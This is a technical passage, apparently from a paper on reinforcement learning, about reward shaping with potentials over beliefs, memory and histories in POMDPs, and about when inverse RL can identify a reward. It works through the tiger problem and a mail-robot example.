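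The belief therefore meets the two conditions from the previous section, because it is sufficient for the expected reward and dynamically closed. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to Åström's work in 1965. In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik developed the first algorithm to use it.

Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough. An agent that is 51 percent sure the tiger is on the left should behave differently from one that is 97 percent sure, although both have the same best guess.

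### An MDP whose states are beliefs

Since beliefs are Markov, they can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP. Its reward is the average of the hidden reward:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s)R(s, a).

The best achievable value V(b) is then the maximum over actions a of ρ(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o|b, a)V(b′), where the sum is over observations o and b′ is the belief that each observation produces.

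Suppose the treasure gives a reward of 10, the tiger gives −100 and each listen gives −1. Opening a door ends the game, and γ is 0.95. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two, opening it has an expected reward of about 6.7, but listening again is worth about 7.2. The best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by three sounds, when the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side is above 0.99. The agent gives up reward to gain information, although its reward function has no term for information. An observer who sees an agent investigate before acting therefore cannot conclude that it values knowledge for its own sake.

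A goal may also depend on past events that the agent could not see. Belardinelli, León and Malvone (2022), in *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information*, show that adding task memory can then overstate how much the agent can earn. In their example, the agent starts in state s₁ with probability 0.3 or in s₂ with probability 0.7, and the two look identical. It passes through s₃, then chooses whether to enter s₁ or s₂, and earns 1 if it ends in a different state from its starting one. If the enlarged model shows the agent its starting state, the optimal value is 1. The real agent cannot see that state, so its best choice is to assume it started in s₂ and enter s₁, which earns 0.7 on average. The remedy is to add the memory to the hidden state and have the agent form beliefs about both together.

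### Potentials on beliefs

In a belief MDP, a potential can be any bounded function φ of the belief. The shaping term γφ(b′) − φ(b) telescopes as before, so every policy's return changes by −φ(b₀).

*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result from the Bellman equation, which relates a belief's value to the values of the beliefs that can follow it. Maximum-entropy policies also stay the same, as they do with potentials on states.

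Some of these potentials correspond to familiar ones. Suppose φ is linear, meaning that φ(b) = Σ b(s)Φ(s) for some function Φ of the hidden state. Averaged over the possible observations, the new belief in s′ equals its predicted probability before the observation, Σ P(s′|s, a)b(s). The expected shaping term is therefore

Σ b(s)[γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)].

Ordinary potential shaping of R gives this belief reward after averaging over the next state. The shaped reward is still an average of rewards on hidden states.

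If φ is not linear, the shaped reward cannot be such an average. Suppose the expected shaping term for some action were a linear function g of the belief. Then φ(b) = γE[φ(b′)] − g(b). Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly gives φ(b) as the expected discounted sum of −g over the beliefs the agent would pass through if it kept repeating the action. The expected value of a linear function of a future belief is linear in the current belief, so φ would be linear, which contradicts the assumption.

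### Curiosity that leaves no trace in behaviour

The entropy of a belief, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log b(s), measures how uncertain the agent is about the state. It is zero when the agent is sure. With natural logarithms, a belief split evenly between two states has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the potential is φ(b) = −H(b), the shaping term is H(b) − γH(b′), which looks like a reward for learning.

In the tiger problem, the first sound lowers the entropy of the agent's belief from 0.69 to 0.42 nats. With γ at 0.95, the agent receives a reward of 0.69 − 0.95 × 0.42 ≈ 0.29 nats. A second sound from the same side gives another 0.29, while one from the other side gives −0.24.

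No reward on hidden states could produce this pattern. If the agent is certain which side the tiger is on, it learns nothing by listening and earns no bonus. A reward on hidden states gives a bonus that is linear in the belief, so a bonus that is zero at both extremes would also be zero in between, but here it is 0.29 at a belief of 0.5.

This apparent curiosity has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the agent never opens a door and can also wait without penalty. If it only waits, its entropy stays at 0.69 and it earns (1 − 0.95) × 0.69 ≈ 0.035 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.69 over an infinite horizon. If it listens once and then waits, it earns 0.29 at first and about 0.021 per step afterwards, which also gives a discounted total of 0.69. Every course of action earns the same total because that total is the entropy of the starting belief.

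An observer who uses beliefs as states therefore cannot tell an agent with this bonus from one without it. This ambiguity does not arise if the observer allows only rewards on hidden states, because that restriction rules out the bonus.

The discount factor in the bonus is essential. Without it, the bonus is simply the drop in entropy, H(b) − H(b′), which a designer might find more natural. This equals the shaping term minus (1 − γ)H(b′), a small penalty for remaining uncertainty at each step that does affect behaviour. A direct penalty of H(b) per step has a larger effect. The table compares the three when listening and waiting carry no penalty of their own and there are no other rewards.

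| Reward at each step | Total if the agent only waits | Total if it listens once, then waits | Value of listening once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(b) − γH(b′) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| H(b) − H(b′) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| −H(b) | −13.86 | −8.72 | 5.14 |

If listening carried a penalty of 0.1, an agent with either of the last two rewards would still listen at the start, but an agent with the first would not.

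### When the task ends

The telescoping argument assumes that the process never ends, or that the potential is zero when it does. If an episode stops after T steps, the total shaping reward is γᵀφ(b_T) − φ(b₀). The first term depends on when the episode ends and what the agent believes then, and the agent may be able to influence both. To preserve the ranking of policies in general, φ must be zero at every terminal state. When all episodes have the same length, φ only needs to take the same value at every possible ending.

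In the tiger problem, opening a door reveals where the tiger is, so the final entropy is zero and the entropy potential meets the condition. But suppose the game ends without revealing anything, and the designer computes the last bonus from the agent's remaining uncertainty. An agent that opens a door at once then collects a total bonus of 0.035, while one that listens first collects about 0.31, so the bonus gives the agent a reason to listen. Setting φ to zero at the end, whatever the agent believes, raises both totals to 0.69 and removes this incentive.

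Heinonen and colleagues use a potential that meets the condition. They model an insect searching for the source of a smell in turbulent air, where it detects the smell only occasionally. The potential depends on the distance to the source and is zero at the source, where the search ends. On a grid of 81 by 41 squares, this shaping helped their algorithm find better policies, but on much smaller grids it was unnecessary and even counterproductive. They warn against rewarding the insect for each detection, because that reward does not come from a potential and the best policy under it would no longer be the one that finds the source fastest.

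### Goals that are about knowledge

Some agents are meant to gather information for its own sake, such as a monitoring system whose only task may be to know where something is. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues proposed the ρ-POMDP, a general model for such goals in which the reward ρ(b, a) can be any function of the belief and need not be an average over hidden states. Many POMDP algorithms rely on the value function being convex in the belief, as it always is when rewards are defined on hidden states. Araya-López and colleagues showed that the value function remains convex if ρ is convex in the belief, as negative entropy is.

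Unlike the entropy potential, these rewards can be detected from behaviour. Suppose an agent can only wait or listen, and listening carries a small negative reward. The agent listens while unsure and stops once it is nearly certain. A penalty on entropy explains this, but no reward on hidden states does. If waiting is better when the tiger is certainly on the left and when it is certainly on the right, then under a reward on hidden states waiting is better at every belief in between, because what the agent hears could never change what it should do.

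In the insect model, a larger problem, the two kinds of goal can lead to very different behaviour. Heinonen and colleagues compared infotaxis, which always takes the step expected to leave the least entropy, with a near-optimal policy for an agent rewarded only for reaching the source. From a starting point 49 steps away, the near-optimal policy averaged 39 steps above the minimum, and infotaxis averaged 75 above it. Infotaxis explored too cautiously, though its searches were rarely very long. But a variant that also considered the distance to the source averaged only 44 steps above the minimum, and more than half of its moves matched those of the near-optimal policy, so an observer with limited data could easily confuse the two.

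### Smaller and approximate summaries

A smaller summary of the history than the belief sometimes works. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as any function of the history that predicts the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. The full history and the belief both qualify. In one maintenance problem, a machine deteriorates, but its condition is hidden until someone inspects it. The agent needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. It can track these without knowing how fast the machine wears out, which it would need to know to compute a belief.

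Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the reward. Suppose the state has two parts that evolve separately, and the reward depends only on the first. The first part is then an information state, and the agent can ignore the second. This is a problem for an observer who does not yet know the reward, because a summary that is sufficient under one candidate reward may leave out what matters under another. The belief over all hidden states is sufficient for every reward on those states.

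Beliefs are often impractical, however, because they vary continuously and computing them requires the transition and observation probabilities. Errors in these probabilities can make a policy perform much worse. When Heinonen and colleagues made the air more turbulent than the insect's model assumed, the near-optimal policy's average delay rose from 39 steps to 349, and infotaxis's rose from 75 to 175.

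Subramanian and colleagues therefore also define an approximate information state, which predicts rewards to within ε and its own next value to within δ. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the resulting bound for discounted problems. Planning with the approximate summary loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γδκ]

compared with the best policy that uses the full history, where κ measures how much the approximate value function varies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95, and ε and δ are both 0.01, with δ measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities. Then κ is at most 10, half the largest possible range of values, and the bound is 4.2, when the highest possible return is 20. Small errors at each step can therefore add up to a fifth of the total in the worst case, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

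*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) replaces the belief with a simpler summary, a window of recent observations. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) approximates the POMDP by an MDP with finitely many states and bounds the difference between their optimal value functions.

An agent can also learn how to summarise its history in memory. In Subramanian and colleagues' approach, it learns a summary that predicts rewards and observations well. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) drops the prediction and trains the memory directly for reward. One neural network gives the probabilities of the next memory value, based on the old value, the last action and the new observation. Another chooses an action from the memory value alone.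 The probability of each step is the product of the two networks' outputs, so its logarithm splits into two terms and the same reward signal can train both networks.

Kar and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including balancing a pole with only velocities visible and treating patients whose drug resistance is hidden. Over ten runs per task, their method had higher median performance at the best point in training than two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' method on all five tasks. The gradient estimates are noisy, and the convergence proof does not guarantee the best possible memory. Still, the results suggest that a useful memory need not represent beliefs, so an observer who assumes that it does may be wrong.

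### What an insufficient summary loses

If a summary is not an information state, the process is no longer Markov from the agent's point of view, and some standard results about MDPs fail. One of these is that a policy that changes over time has no advantage over the best fixed policy. Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which an agent moves along a row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which does not always indicate the right action. With γ at 0.9, the best fixed rule from colours to actions earns about 4, while a sequence of actions set in advance, which ignores the colours, earns the maximum of 10.

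Randomness can also help. In another of their examples, the agent observes and remembers nothing, and its best fixed policy takes one of the two actions with probability 0.39. Similarly, when the mail robot could see only the room, it did best by going right from the hallway half the time.

The most serious problem for an observer is that the reward attached to a summary depends on the agent's policy. The expected reward for an action is an average over the hidden states that the summary lumps together, weighted by how often the policy leads to each. Sinha and Mahajan show that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q(s, a) from experience, then converges to values that depend on the policy that generated the data. In a true MDP, it converges to the same values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

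For example, suppose the mail robot always heads for the hallway from the other two rooms, and goes right from the hallway with probability p, whether or not it has mail. It has mail on a visit to the hallway only if it went left on the previous visit, so in the long run it has mail on a fraction 1 − p of its visits. The average reward in the data for going right from the hallway is therefore 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

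## How a larger state space enlarges the set of equivalent rewards

If a memory is sufficient and dynamically closed, the pairs (s, m) are the states of an ordinary MDP, so the earlier results on equivalent rewards hold with (s, m) in place of s. A potential can now depend on the memory as well as on the environment state, so many more rewards become equivalent.

### Counting the free numbers

For rewards that depend on the state, the memory and the action, Cao and colleagues' formula for maximum-entropy policies becomes

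R(s, m, a) = λ log π(a|s, m) + V(s, m) − γE[V(s′, m′)].

As before, behaviour does not constrain V, which can now be any function of the pairs. If all |S||M| pairs can occur, the reward consists of |S||M||A| numbers. Behaviour fixes |S||M|(|A| − 1) independent combinations of them and leaves |S||M| degrees of freedom, one for each pair. If some pairs cannot occur, the count should exclude them, because nobody can observe what the agent would do there.

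The mail robot has four such pairs and two actions, so its reward consists of eight numbers, four free and four fixed. A model that uses the room alone has six, three free and three fixed. Half the numbers are free in both models. In general the share is 1/|A|, because each extra pair adds |A| unknown rewards, and observing how the agent acts there fixes all but one of them.

If potentials depend on the room alone, the hallway has the same potential with and without mail, so entering the office with mail earns 1 more than entering it without mail, whichever potential we choose. The fourth free number lets the hallway have two potentials, and the gap can then take any value, including zero. Suppose Φ is 1 when the robot has mail and 0 when it does not, with γ at 0.9 as before.

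| Step | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up mail | 0 | 0.9 |
| Any step that begins and ends with mail | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delivering mail | 1 | 0 |
| Any step that begins and ends without mail | 0 | 0 |

The equivalent reward gives the robot a positive reward for collecting mail, a small penalty for holding it and nothing for delivering it. The robot still delivers, because it has to deliver one load before it can collect another. The optimal value of being in the hallway with mail falls from 2.91 to 1.91, a drop of exactly Φ, but the robot's behaviour stays the same. Even an observer who knew the robot's policy perfectly could not tell whether it was rewarded for collecting or for delivering.

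### Memory that behaviour ignores

Suppose the observer's model also records whether the number of deliveries so far is even or odd, which the mail robot ignores. This increases the free numbers from four to eight. If Φ is 1 after an odd number of deliveries and 0 after an even number, the equivalent reward gives 1.9 for the first delivery, −0.1 for every step until the second delivery, and 0 for the second delivery. The pattern then repeats. This reward leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for each delivery, even though it appears to favour odd-numbered deliveries.

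This reward depends on the even-or-odd record, and so does every other equivalent that the record adds. If the observer admits only rewards that do not depend on it, the class shrinks back to its original size. To prove this in general, let s be the original state and m the extra memory, and assume the following:

- the agent's action probabilities do not depend on m;
- m does not affect how the environment moves from s to s′;
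- the reward may depend on s and a, but not on m;
- γ is below 1, the process never ends and V is bounded.

The formula for the reward is then

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s, m) − γE[V(s′, m′)].

Take two memory values m and n that can both occur with the same s. The left-hand side is the same for both, and so is the term with π. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V(s, m) − V(s, n) = γE[V(s′, m′) − V(s′, n′)],

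where m′ and n′ are the memories that follow m and n after the same transition. Let D be the largest gap between V(s, m) and V(s, n), in absolute value, over all states and all such pairs of memories. The right-hand side is γ times an average of gaps, none of them larger than D, so it is at most γD. This also holds for the pair with the largest gap, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. V therefore depends only on s, and R belongs to the original class.

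Cao and colleagues use the same kind of step to prove that each v in their formula is the true value function for the reward it defines. They show that the difference between v and the true value function can be no larger than γ times itself.

The effect of adding a clock to the state depends on γ. Suppose the robot that moves between the mailroom and the office works in runs of exactly ten steps, with no discounting. Adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every run, so behaviour stays the same. A potential that depends only on the room cannot produce this change, because it adds Φ(office) − Φ(office) = 0 when the robot stays in the office. With a clock in the state, the potential can equal the number of steps so far, which adds 1 at each step. Including the clock therefore adds an equivalent reward, even though that reward does not depend on the clock. If the robot instead runs forever with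 γ = 0.9, a constant potential of −10 on both rooms also adds 1 to every reward, so this change does not need a clock.

A clock also affects the environment if it determines when a run ends. An agent may then act differently near the end even though its reward never changes, and its behaviour can reveal more about the reward than usual. In the ten-step runs, a reward on rooms and actions has only four numbers, while a policy that varies with time has up to 20 independent ones. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a constant reward from such behaviour.

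If neither the reward nor the environment depends on m, then neither the value function nor the maximum-entropy policy does. So if an agent's choices vary with m in an environment that does not depend on m, its reward must depend on m. For example, the mail robot usually goes right from the hallway with mail and left without it, so no reward on rooms and actions alone can explain its behaviour. But if an agent's choices do not vary with m, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether its reward depends on m.

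### Restricting what the reward can depend on

In their main results, Skalse and colleagues let a reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state. Many researchers allow only rewards R(s, a) or R(s), and an appendix considers these narrower sets. Narrowing the set can reduce the ambiguity but not increase it, because every equivalent reward in the smaller set was already in the larger one.

If rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible and the Q-function determines the reward completely. According to the appendix, this restriction usually rules out some potential shaping too, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state. Constant potentials are always allowed because they add the same amount to every reward. In a deterministic environment, all potentials are allowed because the state and action determine the next state.

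This account considers shaping and redistribution separately, which makes the class of equivalent rewards look smaller than it is. As Cao and colleagues' formula showed, using the mean of Φ(s′) instead of Φ(s′) keeps the reward a function of only the state and action, so the potential of each state can still be chosen freely. For the robot with the sticky door, a potential of 5 in the office adds 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 to the reward for "go" in the mailroom, whether or not the door opens.

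Requiring rewards to depend only on the current state removes much more freedom. Two equivalent rewards still differ by W(s) − γE[W(s′)] for some function W, but this difference must now be the same for every action available in a state. From the office, the mail robot's two actions lead to the office and to the hallway without mail, so W must be equal in those two states. From the hallway without mail, its actions lead to the mailroom and the office, so W must be equal in those two as well. From the mailroom, its actions lead back to the mailroom and to the hallway with mail, so W must be the same in all four states. Equivalent rewards can therefore differ only by a constant.

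However, the restriction also excludes the robot's actual reward. The robot receives a reward of 1 for being in the office only if it has just delivered mail, and the four states do not record this. Adding an auxiliary state, "office, just delivered", with a reward of 1.11 fixes the problem. The robot receives this reward one step later than before, so discounting by 0.9 brings its value back to 1. The same argument about W applies to all five states, and again only a constant can vary.

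| State in the model | What the reward may depend on | Reward numbers | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Room and action | 6 | 3 |
| Room and mail | Room, mail and action | 8 | 4 |
| Room, mail, and even or odd deliveries | All of these and the action | 16 | 8 |
| Room, mail, and even or odd deliveries | Room, mail and action | 8 | 4 |
| Room and mail, plus "just delivered" | Current state only | 5 | 1 |

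Skalse and colleagues point out that auxiliary states are usually harmless when specifying a task. A designer who prefers to define rewards on states can add whatever states are needed to express the reward, and the enlarged MDP still describes the same task. The choice between R(s, a, s′) and R(s) is then largely notational.

When someone is modelling data, however, the data may not cover the auxiliary states. For example, an observer who knows only how often the robot took each action in each room, with and without mail, cannot tell which visits to the office followed a delivery. An observer who then chooses rewards on the recorded states is assuming that the agent's true reward does not depend on how it reached a state. This assumption is false for the mail robot, but an observer who adopted R(s) for convenience might not notice making it.

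The appendix ends by noting that non-Markov rewards form a still larger set, with new kinds of equivalence. Its example is a 2003 method by Wiewiora and colleagues that lets potentials depend on actions. One version of their bonus depends on both the previous and current actions, so it is not Markov on the original states. When the memory holds the previous state and action, this bonus becomes ordinary potential shaping on the pairs.

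### Potentials that depend on time and history

Most research on such potentials aims to help agents learn faster, but the proofs also show which differences in reward an observer could never detect. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, studied potentials that change over time. Programmers were already using potentials that an algorithm updated during training, and some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise for shaping terms of the form

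γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The terms telescope as usual, and every action's value in state s at time t falls by Φ(s, t), so the best action stays the same. They demonstrated the result with random potentials that never settled down.

This is potential shaping on the pairs (s, t), with the clock as the memory. It works only if the shaping term uses each state's potential from the time the agent arrived there. If a programmer updates Φ and then uses the new version for both s and s′, the amount added for arriving in s no longer matches the amount subtracted for leaving it, and the differences can favour some routes over others.

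Devlin and Kudenko also found that equivalent rewards can lead to different behaviour during learning. With a fixed potential, shaping affects a Q-learning agent in the same way as adding Φ to its initial estimates of Q. With a changing potential, no choice of initial estimates has the same effect, because they are set before the later changes are known. The agent may therefore explore differently, although under the standard conditions it still converges to an optimal policy. An observer could in principle detect a difference during learning that is not visible in the final policy.

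Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, allowed the potential to depend on the whole list h of states visited so far. The shaping term is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), and their proof follows the same steps. The agent cannot change its past, so Φ(h) lowers the value of every available action equally. In their method, people name a few subgoals on the way to the goal, and the potential is proportional to the number the agent has reached. They report faster learning than with other subgoal methods in two navigation tasks and a robot picking task. A potential that was high only at the subgoals worked poorly. With such a potential, the agent would lose the bonus on leaving each subgoal, whereas the number of subgoals reached does not fall.

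This potential uses only a small part of the history, so a counter is enough memory. But the proof assumes that the process never ends. In a task that stops at the goal, the potential must return to zero at the end, and Okudo and Yamada's pseudocode omits this step. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the direct route takes four steps, and a route past one subgoal takes six. With γ at 0.9, the direct route has a return of 0.73 and the longer one 0.59. If the potential is 1 after the subgoal and stays there at the end, the longer route gains 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, for a total of 1.12, and becomes the better choice.

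*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes potentials that only appear to change from those that do change. A potential that depends on a reward machine's state, the current step of a plan, or a belief takes new values as the agent acts, but it is a fixed function on an enlarged state. Other methods revise the function itself during training. To treat such a method as ordinary shaping, the enlarged state would have to include whatever drives the revisions, which could be the entire training history.

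#### When the potential depends on the action

The proofs for time and history work because the potential depends only on things that are already fixed when the agent chooses an action. They fail if the potential also depends on the action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, and their potentials are 0.5 and 0. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, leaving 0.5 and 0.8, so the worse action now looks better. Wiewiora and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the potential back before the agent compares its actions.

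Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential of this kind, which the agent learns during training. They argued that starting the potential at zero would make the correction unnecessary. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The values are off by the current potential, not the initial one, so the bias returns as soon as the agent learns a potential that differs between actions. In a four-square grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the agent never settled on the best route, even when it explored more at the start.

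Adding the current potential back restored the best policy, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward unchanged. In their method, the advice directly influences the agent's choice of action, and this influence fades to zero during training.

#### Repaying a bonus at the end

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) gives a general condition for tasks that end after N steps. The potential Φₜ at step t can depend on anything, including earlier episodes, as long as the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ does not depend on the action at step t. Potentials defined on histories meet this condition if they are zero at step N.

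They also observe that any bonus is already a difference of potentials at every step but the last. For a bonus that depends only on the past, let Φ(h) at step t be the discounted total of all bonuses so far, divided by γᵗ. The shaping term at each step then equals that step's bonus. Setting the potential to zero at the end turns the last shaping term into a penalty that cancels all the earlier bonuses. With γ at 0.9, for example, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a ten-step task leads to a penalty of 2.58 on the last, which has the same discounted value. The agent still receives encouragement early on, but the bonuses add nothing to the total return of any course of action.

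The final penalty that cancels the earlier bonuses grows quickly with the length of the task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with γ at 0.99 the final penalty reached about 10¹⁹. The agent learned to stand still and never scored. Cancelling each bonus one step later worked better, but still did worse than keeping the original bonus without cancelling it. Rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore produce very different agents, and the behaviour of an imperfectly trained agent may not follow the theoretical equivalence classes.

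The 2025 paper also proves that some changes preserve the best policy without being potential-based. Its example is a bonus equal to the original reward, which doubles the reward. The paper's new method adjusts a bonus only where it would change which actions are best. The method's proof assumes that training converges only to policies that no small change would clearly improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method scored higher than earlier methods that preserve the best policy.

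### Does a full history make equivalence empty?

The full history is sufficient memory for any reward, so an observer who wants to avoid mistakes might use it as the state. Every history then has its own free potential. One could object that this makes "equivalent" meaningless, because enough free potentials could turn any reward into any other.

The construction for repaying a bonus shows how this could happen. The difference between any two rewards on histories can be treated as a bonus. The scaled running total of that bonus is a potential on histories, and its shaping terms turn one reward exactly into the other. But this potential is generally not zero when the task ends, and if the task never ends, it can grow so fast that γᵗΦ(hₜ) does not shrink to zero. In both cases the telescoping sum leaves a term that depends on what the agent did, so the two rewards need not lead to the same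 behaviour.

How many rewards are equivalent depends on whether the potential must be zero at the end of the task. In a deterministic task with ten steps and two actions, the agent can act after 1,023 different histories, including the empty one, so a reward function has 2,046 values, one for each history and action. If the potential must be zero at the end, the potentials of those 1,023 histories are free, and behaviour fixes the remaining 1,023 degrees of freedom in the reward. If the potentials of the 1,024 complete histories were also free, shaping could turn any reward function into any other, so all reward functions would be equivalent.

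Potential shaping changes the total discounted reward of every complete run by the same amount if the potential is zero at the end of each run. A maximum-entropy policy on histories therefore determines the totals of all 1,024 runs up to one shared constant, which accounts for the 1,023 fixed numbers. It does not determine when the reward arrives within a run. The agent might receive everything on the last step, or a large reward at the start followed by deductions for whatever it fails to do.

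The objection is therefore wrong if it means that all rewards become equivalent, but it is right that an observer can no longer tell from behaviour which events the agent's reward is for, because reward added at any event can be subtracted at later steps. The agent's action probabilities are also hard to estimate in practice. No history recurs within a run, so an observer would have to restart the agent many times from the same point.

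Restricting the reward removes both problems. Suppose the observer keeps the full history as the state but requires the mail robot's reward to depend only on the room, the mail bit and the action. The earlier proof applies with the rest of the history as m, because it does not require m to be small. V can then depend only on the room and the mail bit, leaving four free numbers instead of one per history. The robot's action probabilities can also depend only on these two facts, so the observer can combine data from every visit to the hallway with mail, however the robot got there.

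This restriction leaves the states unchanged, so the reduction to four comes entirely from the choice of which rewards to admit. Behaviour can show that this choice was too narrow. For instance, if the robot began to skip every second delivery, no reward on the room, the mail bit and the action could explain it. But as long as the robot treats all deliveries alike, its behaviour also fits the reward that gives 1.9 for odd-numbered deliveries and nothing for even ones. An observer can reject that reward only on other grounds, such as its complexity or knowledge of how the robot was trained.

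## What more data can and cannot pin down once the state is enlarged

Observing one maximum-entropy policy in a process that never ends determines the reward only up to one free number per state, so adding memory to the state adds ambiguity. The observer can remove most of this ambiguity by also watching the same agent under another discount factor, in another environment, or in runs that stop after a known number of steps. These methods work well when the agent can influence what the memory records, but otherwise some ambiguity remains even when all of them are used.

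### A second discount factor or environment

If two rewards fit the same policy, their difference D has the form W(s) − γE[W(s′)] for some function W. If they also fit the policy that the true reward produces under a second discount factor γ₂, D must also equal W₂(s) − γ₂E[W₂(s′)] for some function W₂. Cao and colleagues prove that if both equations can hold only when W and W₂ are constant, observing the two policies determines the reward up to a constant.

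Setting the two expressions for D equal gives

W(s) − W₂(s) = E[γW(s′) − γ₂W₂(s′)].

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. The function U = γW − γ₂W₂ must then have the same expected next value for every action available in a state. If only constant functions have this property, U equals some constant c. Then W − W₂ also equals c, and solving the two equations shows that W and W₂ are both constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that this condition on U is necessary as well as sufficient.

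The mail robot meets this condition. U must be equal in any two states that the robot's actions can reach from the same state, and the last section showed that this links all four states. Watching the robot under two discount factors therefore reduces the four free numbers to one.

This settles whether the robot's reward is for collecting mail or for delivering it. Suppose the robot starts in the hallway without mail, collects mail on the first step, returns to the hallway on the second and delivers on the third. A reward of 1 for delivery is worth γ² at the start of the trip. The equivalent reward from the last section, which gives 0.9 for collecting and −0.1 for a step with mail, is worth 0.9 − 0.1γ. Both equal 0.81 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, the delivery reward is worth 0.25 and the other 0.85, so a robot rewarded for collecting goes left from the hallway more often than one rewarded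 for delivering.

The result also holds if the state records whether the number of deliveries is even or odd. From the hallway with mail after an even number of deliveries, one action leads to the mailroom with the record still even, and the other leads to the office, where the record becomes odd. This links the even and odd halves of the model, so U is constant across all eight states. Behaviour under the second discount factor can rule out a reward that favours odd-numbered deliveries, which behaviour under a single discount factor could not.

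The same test works when the transition probabilities change. The observer has one linear equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values of W and W₂. Adding a constant to the reward still satisfies the equations, so their matrix has rank at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix reaches this rank. In their experiment with 18 states and five actions, the matrix reached the required rank of 35 for all 100 random seeds. But some environments are much less informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts, where teaching in one grid recovers a reward that works in both and teaching in the other does not.

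These results require the agent to give every action some probability. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) replace entropy with a penalty on the squared probabilities. An agent choosing between rewards of 0 and 2 then always chooses the 2, so its behaviour does not show how much worse the other option is. Active safety constraints cause a similar problem. If a rule limits the agent to taking the better action three quarters of the time, and the agent is at that limit, raising that action's reward does not change its behaviour.

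### Runs of known length

A single discount factor and a single environment can also be enough if the process stops. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments where the agent acts for a known number of steps T and its reward does not depend on time. The agent's maximum-entropy policy π_t can still change from step to step, as in the ten-step runs of the last section.

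In a deterministic environment, behaviour determines how the total rewards of any two runs from the same starting state compare. To see this, write the formula for the reward at each step, multiply it by γᵗ and add up the results along a run. The values cancel in pairs, which leaves

total reward = V₀(s₀) + λ Σ γᵗ log π_t(a_t|s_t).

The observer knows everything on the right except V₀(s₀), which is the same for every run from s₀. The observer must then work out the reward of each state-action pair from each run's total reward. With no discounting, that total is the sum of the pairs' rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the pair occurs in the run. Kim and colleagues show that, with one starting state, the observer can solve for the pairs' rewards, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix of these counts has rank |S||A|.

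Because the number of runs can grow exponentially with T, listing them all soon becomes impractical. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, instead write one equation for each step, reachable state and action, with the rewards and values as unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when it can vary in only one dimension across the solutions. A computer can check this in polynomial time, and the test also covers random transitions.

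Kim and colleagues also give a condition that can be checked without listing runs. It uses a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. The graph is aperiodic if the greatest common divisor of its cycle lengths is 1. If every pair can eventually lead to every other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for all sufficiently long runs exactly when the graph is aperiodic.

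A single action that leaves the state unchanged makes such a graph aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1. The mail robot has two of these self-loops, going right in the office without mail and going left in the mailroom with mail. Cao and colleagues show that if the starting state has a self-loop and every other state is at most d steps away, runs of d + 1 steps are long enough. The hallway with mail is three steps from the robot's starting state, so four-step runs suffice.

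### Why the end of a run matters

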